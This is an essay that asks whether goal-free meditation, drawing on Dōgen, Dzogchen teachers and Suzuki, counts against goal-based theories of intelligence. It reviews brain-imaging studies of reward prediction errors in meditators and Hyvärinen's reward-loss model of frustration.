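Teachers of Dzogchen, a Tibetan tradition whose name means "Great Perfection", go further and deny that the highest practice is meditation. In *Introducing the Unaltered Ground Just As It Is*, Longchen Rabjam has the student gaze into a clear sky and remain in "undistracted non-meditation". The student should not concentrate on an object, try to get rid of thoughts, or drift into blankness.

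In *Self-Liberating Meditation*, Patrul Rinpoche tells meditators not to adjust, improve, block or cultivate anything. He lists the mistakes of people who think of themselves as great meditators. Some watch for each thought as a cat watches for a mouse. Others crave a good session and squeeze their minds to get one, or make their minds vacant. All of them are trying to produce a particular state. Patrul nearly always advises them to settle into whatever is already happening, even if that is the search for a better state.

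The modern essay *True Meditation Is Without Effort or Purpose* argues more generally that people do everything to bring about some future change in the mind, the body or the world, and that meditation interrupts this. If that is right, meditation is the only human activity not aimed at future change.

### Meditation with an open aim

Most meditation does pursue a goal. In *The path to contentless experience in meditation*, Woods, Windt and Carter (2022) compared three practices that are supposed to lead to an experience without thoughts, perceptions or images. They drew on 135 texts by experts in these practices and called the experience the "goal-state".

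One of the three, shamatha, trains attention to be stable and vivid. Alan Wallace, the expert whose texts they used, compares stability to putting a telescope on a firm platform and vividness to polishing its lenses. A meditator might attend to the sensations of breathing and check from time to time how well it is going. She relaxes if her attention has become agitated and takes a fresh interest in the breath if it has become dull. She is clearly pursuing a goal, since she knows what state she wants, compares it with the state she is in, and corrects the difference. Shamatha's further purpose is to prepare people for insight meditation and, through that, for enlightenment.

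Another of the practices, Stillness Meditation, looks more like just sitting. It has no object of attention, and one of its teachers describes it as "doing nothing". But it began in the 1960s as a treatment for anxiety and pain, so people have an obvious reason to do it.

Dōgen kept zazen apart from practices that aim at calm or insight, and said that his teachers in China had never heard of any patriarch combining them. The Tibetan teachers are less strict. Wallace presents shamatha as part of Dzogchen, and Jigme Lingpa warns in *Directly Seeing the Natural State* that people who try to treat every thought as already awakened, before their insight is clear, end up in vague confusion. So in Dzogchen, practice without a goal tends to follow a good deal of practice with one.

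### Activities that are complete at every moment

Dōgen's view that sitting leads to nothing further resembles Aristotle's older idea that someone building a house has not yet built it, but someone looking at a view has already seen it. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya, 2014) discusses a related test, in which Aristotle ranked goods by whether people value them for themselves or for the sake of something else. People want wealth for what it buys. They value just actions both for themselves and for the sake of other things. Aristotle thought contemplation was worth choosing only for itself, because nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating.

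Setiya asks why a successful life can feel empty. He imagines a scientist who values discovery for its own sake, but who solves one problem after another and begins to see her life as endless striving. Schopenhauer thought everyone was in this position, swinging between the pain of wanting what they lack and the boredom of having nothing to want.

Setiya's solution is to care more about atelic activities, which have no end point. People can stop these activities but cannot complete them, as Philosophy Talk's *Philosophy of the Midlife Crisis* explains. A stroll is one example, unlike a walk home, which is complete when the walker reaches the front door. The scientist can keep her projects. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, a summary of Setiya's paper, includes his advice to solve a problem in order to be at work, instead of working only to solve the problem.

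Just sitting is atelic, which makes sense of Dōgen's claim that a single moment of it lacks nothing. But an atelic activity can still have an aim. Someone out for a stroll aims to be strolling, and will go round a fallen tree to continue. A reward function can describe this aim. Suppose she receives a reward of 1 for each minute of strolling, with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute. If she can go on indefinitely, the value of her situation is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however long she has been out. If she were instead walking home for a reward of 1 on arrival, the value would rise from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 over the last three minutes. The stroller has a goal, but she makes no progress towards completing it. If just sitting is like a stroll, step 2 is false as it stands, and its defender can say only that the sitter has no goal beyond sitting.

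### Acting for no reason

Perhaps people can act without even that much of a goal. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people act intentionally when they act for a reason, which consists of a desire and a belief. Someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Rosalind Hursthouse argued that this leaves out "arational" actions, such as jumping for joy or throwing an uncooperative tin opener out of the window. On her account, a person acts arationally when she acts intentionally, does not act for a reason, and would not have acted that way without being in the grip of an emotion (Bloom 2010, *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*). Hursthouse thought that only an absurd belief could complete a Davidsonian explanation of such an action. For example, a woman who tears up a photograph of someone she hates does not believe that she is tearing up the person.

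Bloom defends Davidson with a dilemma. If the woman has recognised that she is angry, she wants to express her anger and believes that tearing the photograph will do so, which gives her an ordinary reason. If she has not recognised it, the tearing is like a reflex and so is not intentional. But a child who jumps for joy may have no thought about her emotion, and she can still stop at once if someone is asleep downstairs, whereas people can't usually stop a reflex like that. Hursthouse is probably right that some intentional actions serve no further purpose.

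Her examples still don't describe meditation well. They depend on strong emotion, whereas sitters are usually calm. She also explains them by desire alone, so the people in them want to do what they are doing, even if they want nothing from it. Idle actions such as humming or doodling are a closer match, and so are habits. In *Habits in Action*, Pollard (2002) describes habits as automatic, done without deliberation or trying, but still under the person's control. A monk who has sat every morning for thirty years may sit down in much this way.

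The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic from about the fourth century BC, contains a famous description of effortless action. A cook's knife is still sharp after nineteen years of carving oxen because he passes the blade through the gaps between the joints. He no longer needs to look at the ox, but when he comes to a difficult place, he slows down and works very carefully. He isn't straining and may not be thinking about his goal, but it still guides his hands, and he would notice if he cut the wrong part. This kind of effortless action therefore doesn't support step 2.

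### Reasons, aims and regulation

The most common objection to the claim that meditation has no goal is that people meditate for reasons. In Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), Stephen Zerfas, whose company runs meditation retreats, says that meditation "always has a goal", whether that is less stress, enlightenment or being a kinder parent. He thinks teachers' denials of this are false but help people relax, which is why teachers make them. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests that people can have a goal in meditating without having it in mind at the time. He compares this to dating in order to find a spouse, when it is better not to think about marriage over dinner.

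Greenberg's distinction is important but needs one more part. A person's reason for sitting down to meditate can differ from their aim while meditating, and both differ from processes in the brain and body that maintain stability without the person aiming at anything.

| Activity | Reason for starting | Aim while doing it | Regulation without an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | To feel rested tomorrow | None | Breathing, temperature |
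| Walking home | To be at home | To reach home | Breathing, balance |
| Shamatha | To train attention | To keep attention steady and vivid | Breathing, balance |
| Just sitting | To awaken or feel calmer | Disputed | Breathing, balance |

Zerfas's objection is hasty, because a person can begin an activity for the sake of a goal without pursuing that goal during it. A student may go to bed early to do well in an exam, but she is not pursuing a good mark while she sleeps. Similarly, a person who took up zazen to cure her anxiety might pursue nothing once she is sitting.

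People can have a goal without thinking about it. A driver who is daydreaming about dinner is still trying to get home, as she shows by going back when she misses a turn. Similarly, we can ask whether meditators who drift out of some state bring themselves back because they want to be in it.

Beginners clearly pursue a goal when they meditate. Dōgen tells them to sit with their ears in line with their shoulders, their nose in line with their navel, their tongue against the palate and their eyes open. Suzuki recommends counting breaths. Patrul warns against adjusting anything, yet he gives a remedy for each kind of trouble, such as bringing out the clarity of awareness when the mind is foggy. Thompson (2012), in *Contemplative Neuroscience as an Approach to Volitional Consciousness*, treats meditation in general as the voluntary regulation of mental states and regards attention and awareness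 as trainable skills. That description fits a beginner in a Zen hall almost as well as it fits someone practising shamatha.

With experience, some of this correcting may happen without the person doing it. A standing person sways slightly all the time, and her muscles correct the sway without her deciding to. A practised meditator's muscles may keep her back upright in the same way. Patrul says that the troubles he describes arise only for beginners, and that people who know the natural state of the mind don't need to look, meditate or correct. If he is right about them, they are the best candidates for step 2.

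A critic could argue that regulation is also goal pursuit. Sutton's standard is that a system has a goal if it is useful to think of it that way, and this might well include a body that keeps its temperature steady. Active inference would describe the body as seeking the observations it prefers. But then a person in dreamless sleep also pursues goals. Meditation would not be a counterexample to the claim that the mind always pursues goals, but only because no living person could be one.

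### Is meditation a mental action?

In *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, Upton and Brent (2018) argue that meditators do a great deal. They argue against Galen Strawson, who thinks people control very little of their own thinking. In his view, people can set their minds on a problem or bring their attention back to it, but the thoughts arrive automatically. Strawson compares this to jumping off a wall, where the jump is an action but the fall is not.

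Upton and Brent list 13 kinds of mental action in meditation, including introducing a focus, keeping it, removing it, and making a feeling stronger or weaker. They accept that some of these amount to triggering new thoughts or feelings, as Strawson would expect. But clearing the mind of a thought without replacing it probably doesn't. Keeping attention steady may not either. A beginner has to refocus repeatedly, whereas an expert's attention may just continue.

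The meditators they describe have the explicit goal of mental silence. Their only example of Zen is reflection on koans, the puzzling sayings that some Zen teachers give their students, so they do not discuss just sitting. The closest practice they describe is open awareness, in which the meditator monitors her experience without focusing on anything in it. She still has to notice when she has become distracted and return to monitoring. Someone who does this while just sitting has an aim, however gentle.

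If she has stopped doing it, the dispute with Strawson matters. He holds that a settled mind is something that happens to the meditator, like the fall after a jump. Upton and Brent reply, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, that if a person jumps in order to reach the ground, falling to the ground is part of what she intentionally does. By that standard, a settled mind is part of the meditator's action if she sat down to bring it about. This makes the settled state the result of a goal, but it doesn't show that she is still pursuing the goal once she has reached it.

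The evidence for such a state comes mostly from meditators' own reports, and people can fail to notice what is driving them. The volunteers who favoured the cocaine button, for example, didn't know they were doing so. Upton and Brent think introspection is more reliable than its critics believe, and cite a study in which expert meditators judged their own sensitivity to touch more accurately than novices did. Although this is encouraging, judging one's sense of touch is different from detecting one's motives. Meditators may feel that they have no goal while still pursuing one.

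Researchers could go beyond meditators' reports by adapting Adams's test for habits, in which he spoiled a reward and watched whether animals still worked for it. Partway through a retreat, they could persuade some meditators that more sitting would not bring the calm they had hoped for. Some might not come back the next day, but that would be evidence only about their reasons for starting to sit. If those who came back sat less upright or let their attention wander for longer, the hope of calm had probably been guiding them during the sitting as well. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might be difficult to persuade a committed Zen student that more sitting would not bring calm.

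### Trying not to try

Ken Spiker, a student of Suzuki's, recalls in *Zen Is Right Here* that he once asked Suzuki why anybody would do zazen without a gaining idea. Suzuki replied that he himself still had one gaining idea. When Spiker asked what it was, Suzuki said it was a secret.

The teachers who forbid goals also promise results. According to a listener's notes on the lecture *Give up gaining ideas and just sit*, Suzuki (1966) told his students that "enlightenment will come" if they did what the title says. Dōgen tells people not to intend to become a buddha, but he also says that anyone who wants the awakened state should "urgently work" at it. Patrul's subtitle describes his text as a method for attaining enlightenment. A verse in Drikung Tucson's *Mahamudra Meditation* (2019) asks meditators to "persistently strive" in a mind free of concepts. Jigme Lingpa says both that there is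 nothing to meditate on and that one must devote every effort to it.

Meditating without a goal is difficult. A meditator who tries to have no goal has made that her goal, so she fails. If she doesn't try, her ordinary habits of wanting and planning will presumably continue.

Part of the solution is that trying and not trying can happen at different times. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep will stay awake, but she can darken the room, lie down and count sheep. She has a goal while she does these things and loses it when she falls asleep, without contradiction. A meditator can likewise arrange her posture and count her breaths. Suzuki calls concentration an aid and not the true purpose of Zen. There would be a contradiction only if the meditator had to keep trying in order to stay in the goalless state, as people must to hold their breath.

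Trying may also fade over years instead of minutes. Study Buddhism's *Meditation on Mahamudra* explains that meditation in this Tibetan tradition must begin with concepts and later leave behind those that involve striving. Jigme Lingpa mentions a four-level scheme that ends in non-meditation. This fits Collins's model, in which a habit process keeps repeating what working memory first found. Someone who acquired an ability in pursuit of a goal may later use it without that goal. But Jigme Lingpa adds that people who have seen the natural state still need effort, because they can fall back until they are stable in it. Most meditators are probably still trying most of the time.

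Dōgen avoids the paradox differently, by denying that there is anything to attain. If sitting is already awakening, the sitter needs no plan for reaching it. She only has to intend to sit, and that intention succeeds at every moment. This is the most coherent reading of just sitting, but it makes the practice atelic (without an endpoint) rather than aimless, because the sitter still aims to sit.

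A remaining worry is that not striving is itself an aim. It is one for a meditator who keeps checking whether she is striving. Patrul recognises this problem when he describes people who ask themselves, "Is this it or not?" He tells them to settle into the mind that is asking. If they manage to, they stop checking and no longer have the aim, but both continue if they turn his advice into another thing to check.

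### How someone without craving could act

Buddhist philosophers face a larger version of the same problem. According to Buddhist teaching, craving causes suffering, and a buddha has ended craving. But the Buddha taught for decades after his awakening. If Davidson was right that every intentional action needs a desire, then either the Buddha still wanted something or he did not teach intentionally.

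One answer is that craving is only one kind of wanting. The Buddhist scriptures in Pali usually call craving *taṇhā*, but they also use the word *chanda*, which can mean a wholesome wish to do something. Zerfas borrows a description of most goals as contracts people make with themselves to be unhappy until they get what they want. Craving would then be wanting under such a contract, and a buddha could want to help people without making himself miserable when they didn't listen. Schopenhauer would object that all wanting is painful because it implies a lack. Setiya's example of a scientist suggests otherwise, since working on an unsolved problem isn't pure suffering.

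The other answer is that a buddha responds without wanting anything. Years of practice might have shaped his responses so that he helps when he sees someone suffering, much as the list of chess moves produces a winning move without representing winning. Dōgen sometimes writes like this, as when he claims that a person sitting in zazen helps all other beings imperceptibly, in a stillness "beyond human artifice".

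That account makes it harder to understand how a buddha teaches. Waddell and Abe note that the Buddha taught two types of practice because some people awaken quickly and others gradually. A teacher who adapts his method to the student seems to be guided by what the student will understand, which is a goal. A fixed set of responses could match this only if it already covered every kind of student. Dōgen's case also favours the first answer. He writes that he settled the great matter of his life in China and then, as soon as he was home, vowed to spread the teaching for the sake of all beings, a vow he compares to a heavy burden on his shoulders. Freedom from craving, if people can achieve it, is probably compatible with having goals, so it does not show that anyone acts without them.

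### Does just sitting exercise intelligence?

If some experienced meditators really do sit for a while with no aim, then people don't pursue goals at every waking moment. This doesn't contradict step 1, because intelligence might be only part of the mind. People in dreamless sleep pursue no goals either, and nobody thinks that refutes a theory of intelligence. McCarthy also defined intelligence as part of an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them, just as chess players don't lose their skill when they fall asleep.

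Sitting without an aim counts against a goal-based theory of intelligence only if it exercises intelligence. The best reason to think it does is that the meditator perceives clearly. Suzuki says the true purpose of Zen is to see things as they are, and seeing accurately is something intelligent creatures do. They can do it without having a goal at the time. People notice that it has started to rain without trying to find out, and Tolman's rats learned much of their maze without food. If a meditator notices sounds and thoughts accurately and remembers them afterwards, she is using some of the same abilities.

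Noticing rain is as good an example of perception without a goal as Zen meditation is. Defenders of a goal-based theory can reply to both examples that perception belongs to intelligence because it helps people achieve things at other times. Silver and colleagues would say that a person's eyesight serves reward even though she sometimes looks at nothing in particular.

The experiences that seem freest of goals are also the hardest to count as intelligent. In the contentless state that Woods and colleagues describe, the meditator has no thoughts or perceptions, so she has nothing to understand or solve. As soon as she begins to solve something, she seems to have a goal again. A mathematician may have an idea while sitting quietly and not looking for one, but it counts as a solution because it answers a question she asked earlier. A better counterexample would be someone who reasons well about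 a hard problem without ever having wanted to solve it, but none of these teachers describes such a person.

A meditator still has goals while she meditates, so she can get up and answer questions. This makes her easier to study than the agents without objectives that Legg and Hutter set aside. If she smells smoke in the meditation hall, she will look for the fire and warn the others. Someone who responds this way is more than what Sutton called a behaving system, even if she was pursuing nothing a moment before.

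## What meditation does to reward signals in the brain

Meditators can fail to notice what drives them, so researchers have also looked at how their brains respond to reward. *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task* (Kirk and Montague, 2015) compared 28 experienced meditators with 30 controls of similar age, education and income. The meditators had practised for about ten years on average, and most came from a Zen centre in the American southwest.

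### Juice that comes late

Each volunteer lay in a brain scanner and saw a yellow light. Six seconds later, a pump squirted a little fruit juice into their mouth. After 45 of these trials, the juice sometimes came at ten seconds instead of six. A brain that computes prediction errors should then produce a negative error at six seconds, when the juice fails to come, and a positive error at ten, when it arrives unexpectedly.

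In the control group, both positive and negative errors changed activity in the putamen, a part of the striatum. The meditators' responses were so weak that Kirk and Montague could detect them only with a very lenient statistical test. That contrast alone does not prove that the groups differ, but their direct comparison found a modest difference in the left putamen only (z = 2.42 for positive errors and 2.28 for negative). With groups of this size, that is a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The true gap is probably smaller, because imaging studies usually report the spot where the difference is largest.

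During the first 23 trials, the meditators' putamen responded to juice as strongly as the control group's did, so they were not simply indifferent to it. In the later trials, juice also produced more activity in their posterior insula, a region that registers sensations from inside the body. Kirk and Montague suggest that the meditators were paying more attention to these sensations, but did not ask the volunteers what they were attending to.

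This experiment can't show that meditation caused the difference, since people who react less to surprises may be more likely to take up Zen. It also provides little evidence about what happens during meditation, because Kirk and Montague told everyone to watch the light and swallow the juice, and did not ask anyone to meditate.

### Eight weeks of training

In *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*, Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues (2019) dealt with the first problem by assigning people to training at random. For the juice task, 17 people had eight weeks of mindfulness training and 18 had a different training of the same length. Another 20 had no training, but the researchers told them just before the scan to focus on their breathing.

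The left putamen responded to unexpected juice in both comparison groups but not in the mindfulness group. The mindfulness group's posterior insula responded more strongly to juice of either kind. The putamen showed a similar pattern for negative errors, but the result was not significant after correction for the number of brain locations tested.

The people given just the breathing instruction were the only ones asked to do anything like meditation during the task, and their putamen responded to the surprise as usual. The weaker response therefore seems to come from weeks of practice, not from attending to the breath at the time.

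A weaker prediction error is not the same as a weaker response to reward. Researchers measure the error by subtracting the response to expected juice from the response to unexpected juice. If the response is 4 for expected juice and 10 for unexpected juice, the difference is 6. It would fall to zero if the response to unexpected juice dropped to 4, but also if the brain kept responding at 10 to juice it had learned to expect. Kirk and colleagues found some of both. In the mindfulness group, the response to expected juice did not fade with repetition, and the response did not rise when the juice came late.

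Kirk and Montague had suggested that attention to the present might make every future state seem equally valuable. If so, a light that predicts juice should produce little response in meditators. But Kirk and colleagues found no difference among the three groups in how the putamen responded to the light, so all three had apparently learned that it predicted juice.

The team scanned the juice groups only after training, so such small groups may have differed by chance before it began. To avoid this problem, the team ran a second experiment, scanning 45 other people before and after training. Each person saw a card numbered from 1 to 9 and guessed whether the next card, from 0 to 10, would be higher or lower. A correct guess won a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar. If the first card is a 9, guessing "lower" should win 90% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = $0.80 and a win produces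 an error of only 0.20. If the first card is a 5, the chances are even and a win produces an error of 1.

Before training, activity in the left putamen tracked the chance of winning in both groups. After training, it did so only in the control group. This is the best evidence that mindfulness training itself changes the brain's response. However, the analysis used the odds when the first card appeared, so the result may reflect predicted reward as much as prediction error. The team found no difference for negative prediction errors.

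The effect may also depend on what people train for. *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses* describes a controlled study of people who badly wanted to change how they ate. After the training, their midbrains responded less to the prospect of food, relative to the prospect of money.

### Five minutes of breathing

Shorter practice may have a different effect. In *Brief mindfulness-based meditation enhances the speed of learning following positive prediction errors* (Golubickis, Tan and colleagues, 2024), volunteers either followed a five-minute recording about mindful breathing or spent five minutes on a shape puzzle. Everyone then saw three pairs of Japanese characters and tried to learn by trial and error which character in each pair was more often correct. The better character was correct 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the pair.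 The team analysed data from 55 people after excluding five who did not learn the task.

Over the whole task, the meditators chose the better character 73% of the time and the puzzle group 74%. In the first 30 trials, however, meditation improved performance on the 70% pair. The team fitted a model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. It gave a probability of about 94% that the meditators learned faster from positive errors, and showed little difference for negative ones. The meditators also explored more, in that their choices followed their learned values less closely. This makes the faster learning less certain, because fast learning with a weak influence on choice can produce much the same behavior as slower learning with a stronger influence. The clearest effect was that meditators needed more evidence before they chose.

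These results do not directly contradict Kirk's, because the studies examined different terms of the rule V ← V + αδ. Kirk looked for brain activity related to the error δ in the juice experiments, while Golubickis and colleagues estimated the learning rate α from choices. If practice halved the error signal from 0.4 to 0.2 but doubled the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.5, V would still change by 0.1. The juice task also required no choices, so it could not show whether the meditators would have learned differently.

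Golubickis and colleagues suggest that a little meditation strengthens the effect of positive prediction errors, while a lot weakens it. Long practice may raise the background level of dopamine, so a burst would stand out less. Kirk's group that received a single breathing instruction still showed the usual response, which fits part of this idea. To test it properly, researchers would have to give the same task to people with minutes, weeks and years of practice, scan them and measure their choices.

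### Bliss without an outside reward

Other meditators set out to feel joy. The jhanas are a Buddhist sequence of eight states of deep absorption, the first few of which are intensely pleasant. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports scans of a 53-year-old man who had practised for about 6,000 hours. He compared the second jhana to "opening a birthday gift and getting exactly what you most wished for".

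Averaged over the second to fifth jhanas, the signal from his nucleus accumbens was 0.88% higher than at rest (t = 3.5). Areas for movement, sight and hearing were less active than at rest, so he was unlikely to be producing the joy by rocking slightly or picturing a happy memory. But the increase in the accumbens was clear only in the second jhana. In the third, which he also described as blissful, its activity fell almost to the resting level.

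A prediction error does not easily explain this rise. The man had entered these states many times, so a TD learner would already predict the joy, and its error when the joy arrived would have shrunk. The scan also could not distinguish dopamine from the brain's opioids, which act in nearly the same place. Wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems, so the signal could reflect pleasure more than any desire for it.

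Hagerty and colleagues speculate that the meditator kept the reward going by giving himself tiny tasks in rapid succession, such as noticing the last moment of an in-breath and then the pause after it. Each success would bring a small reward. If they are right, he was pursuing goals much faster than people normally do.

Dopamine itself has been harder to measure. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, covers Kjaer and colleagues' study of Yoga Nidra, a form of deep guided relaxation. They used a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors. Less of the tracer bound to receptors in the ventral striatum during the practice, which suggests more dopamine was present. This is better evidence about dopamine than blood flow is, but the method averages over many minutes, so it can't distinguish brief bursts from a slow rise.

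In the first group study of the jhanas, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 meditators with an average of about 20,500 hours of practice. They measured how closely activity at each point in the brain rose and fell with activity at neighbouring points, which they treat as an index of local activity. This index was lower in the jhanas than in ordinary mental tasks, such as counting down from 10,000 in fives, in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the substantia nigra, where many dopamine neurons lie. By contrast, Hagerty and colleagues had found more activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex.

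Both results could be correct. Neighbouring points can become less synchronised while their average activity rises, and Hagerty's study compared its subject's meditation with rest, not with counting. He may also have been unusual. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* reports 27 scans of another advanced meditator, but repeated scans of one person can't show what is typical. The evidence that blissful meditation engages the reward system is suggestive but comes from very few people.

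### Feeling an impulse and staying still

In 2019 Antoine Lutz, Jérémie Mattout and Giuseppe Pagnoni, who also worked on the eight-week study, proposed that practice might change prediction errors because of what meditators refrain from doing. *Recognizing Mind Wandering* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) summarises such accounts as interpreting meditation in terms of precision weighting and the regulation of habitual responses.

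Precision is the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a sensation, depending on how reliable it takes each to be. What a person perceives is a weighted average:

perception = (weight of prediction × prediction + weight of sensation × sensation) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose a meditator has an itch. She predicts discomfort of 8 out of 10, but the signal from her skin is 4. If the prediction has three times the weight of the signal, she feels (3 × 8 + 1 × 4) ÷ 4 = 7.

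In active inference, actions begin as predictions too. The brain predicts the feeling of scratching, briefly gives less weight to the sensations of a still hand, and moves the hand so that the prediction comes true. If the meditator feels the urge but stays still, that prediction fails, and the itch usually fades anyway. Over many episodes, the brain could learn to give the habitual prediction less weight and the sensation more. With the weights reversed, to 1 for the prediction of 8 and 3 for the sensation of 4, the same itch feels like (1 × 8 + 3 × 4) ÷ 4 = 5 instead of 7, and the urge to scratch is weaker.

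In a related explanation for their juice results, Kirk and colleagues propose that training makes the brain's predictions less definite. Suppose an untrained brain gives a 90% chance to juice at six seconds and 10% to juice at ten. Ignoring what it could learn from the missing juice at six seconds, its errors are 0.1 when the juice comes on time and 0.9 when it comes late. A brain that gives each time a 50% chance has an error of 0.5 in both cases, so the difference between them is zero. This fits the finding that the response to expected juice did not fade and the response to late juice did not rise. But nobody measured when the volunteers expected the juice, so the fit could be a coincidence.

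Even if this account correctly describes how people stop following impulses, it doesn't show that they stop having aims. Kavi and colleagues note that someone meditating on the breath explicitly intends to attend to it, although keeping to that intention takes less effort with practice.

### Why a reward maximiser is never satisfied

The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen begins with suffering. Hyvärinen (2024), in *Summary of “Painful Intelligence”*, describes a book that models human suffering with methods from AI. In the chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, he identifies frustration with reward loss:

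reward loss = expected reward − obtained reward (or zero, if the agent gets more than it expected)

His example is a robot that gets a reward for each speck of dust it cleans up. Suppose it usually gets 4 units of reward a day, then spends three days in a very dusty building where it gets 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, its expectations change like this:

| Day | Expected reward | Obtained reward | Prediction error |
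|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 4 | −5.25 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 4 | −2.63 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 4 | −1.31 |

The robot's expectation soon rises in the dusty building, and rooms that used to meet it then fall short. If the robot stays in ordinary rooms, its negative errors will eventually add up to 10.5, the same total as its positive errors. Each error moves the expectation by half the error's size, so if the expectation returns to where it began, it must have moved down as much as up.

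Hyvärinen concludes that an agent built to maximise reward is insatiable, and that evolution has built people this way. His conclusion combines two ideas, maximising reward and being endlessly frustrated. A maximiser will always take more reward if it can get it, but it need not be frustrated. Before the robot found the dusty building, it expected 4 and got 4, so it had no reward loss. Maximising reward also doesn't always mean wanting more of the same thing. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal that has drunk enough finds more water punishing. The endless frustration comes from expectations that rise with success when the available rewards do not keep up.

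The chapter *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* extends the formula:

frustration = perceived reward loss × certainty × attention × (number of mental replays + 1)

Suppose someone expects praise worth 6 and gets praise worth 2. If she is certain of the loss, gives it her full attention and replays it five times, her frustration is 4 × 1 × 1 × 6 = 24, where the 6 counts the first experience and the five replays. If she had expected only 5, given the loss half her attention and replayed it once, her frustration would have been 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

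In *Retraining neural networks by meditation*, Hyvärinen argues that practice can lower each of these terms. Watching breaths, sounds and pleasures end gives the unconscious networks that predict reward examples to learn from, so they predict less of it. Telling oneself that nothing lasts has little effect on them. As the mind becomes quieter, it replays fewer losses. People who learn to observe their thoughts from a distance also pay less attention to the losses and treat them as less certain. Finally, a practised meditator may notice a desire before she commits to a goal and starts planning for it, and if she lets the desire pass, she avoids the possibility of failing at that goal.

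The brain evidence supports this theory less than it first appears to. Frustration comes from negative errors, but Kirk and colleagues found their clearest effects for positive ones. After eight weeks of training, the result for negative errors was not significant after statistical correction in the juice task and was absent in the money task. Lower expectations should also make expected rewards more surprising, which could explain why the response to expected juice did not fade, but not why the response to late juice did not rise. None of these experiments measured whether people with weaker errors suffered less.

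### Reward signals and goals

A person with a weaker reward signal may still have a goal. A rat that knows its maze perfectly has no prediction error when it reaches the food, but it may still have run there to eat. Likewise, the meditators in the scanner followed instructions to watch a light, regardless of the activity in their putamen.

A reward response does not show that a person is pursuing a goal either. Kirk's volunteers received juice whatever they did, so they were not working for it when their brains responded. The jhana meditator had set out to reach a blissful state, but the rise in his nucleus accumbens activity does not show whether he was still trying to get anything once he had reached it.

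None of these experiments scanned people while they were just sitting. Researchers who did so would still need a behavioural test, such as the adapted version of Adams's, to tell a goal from a reward signal.
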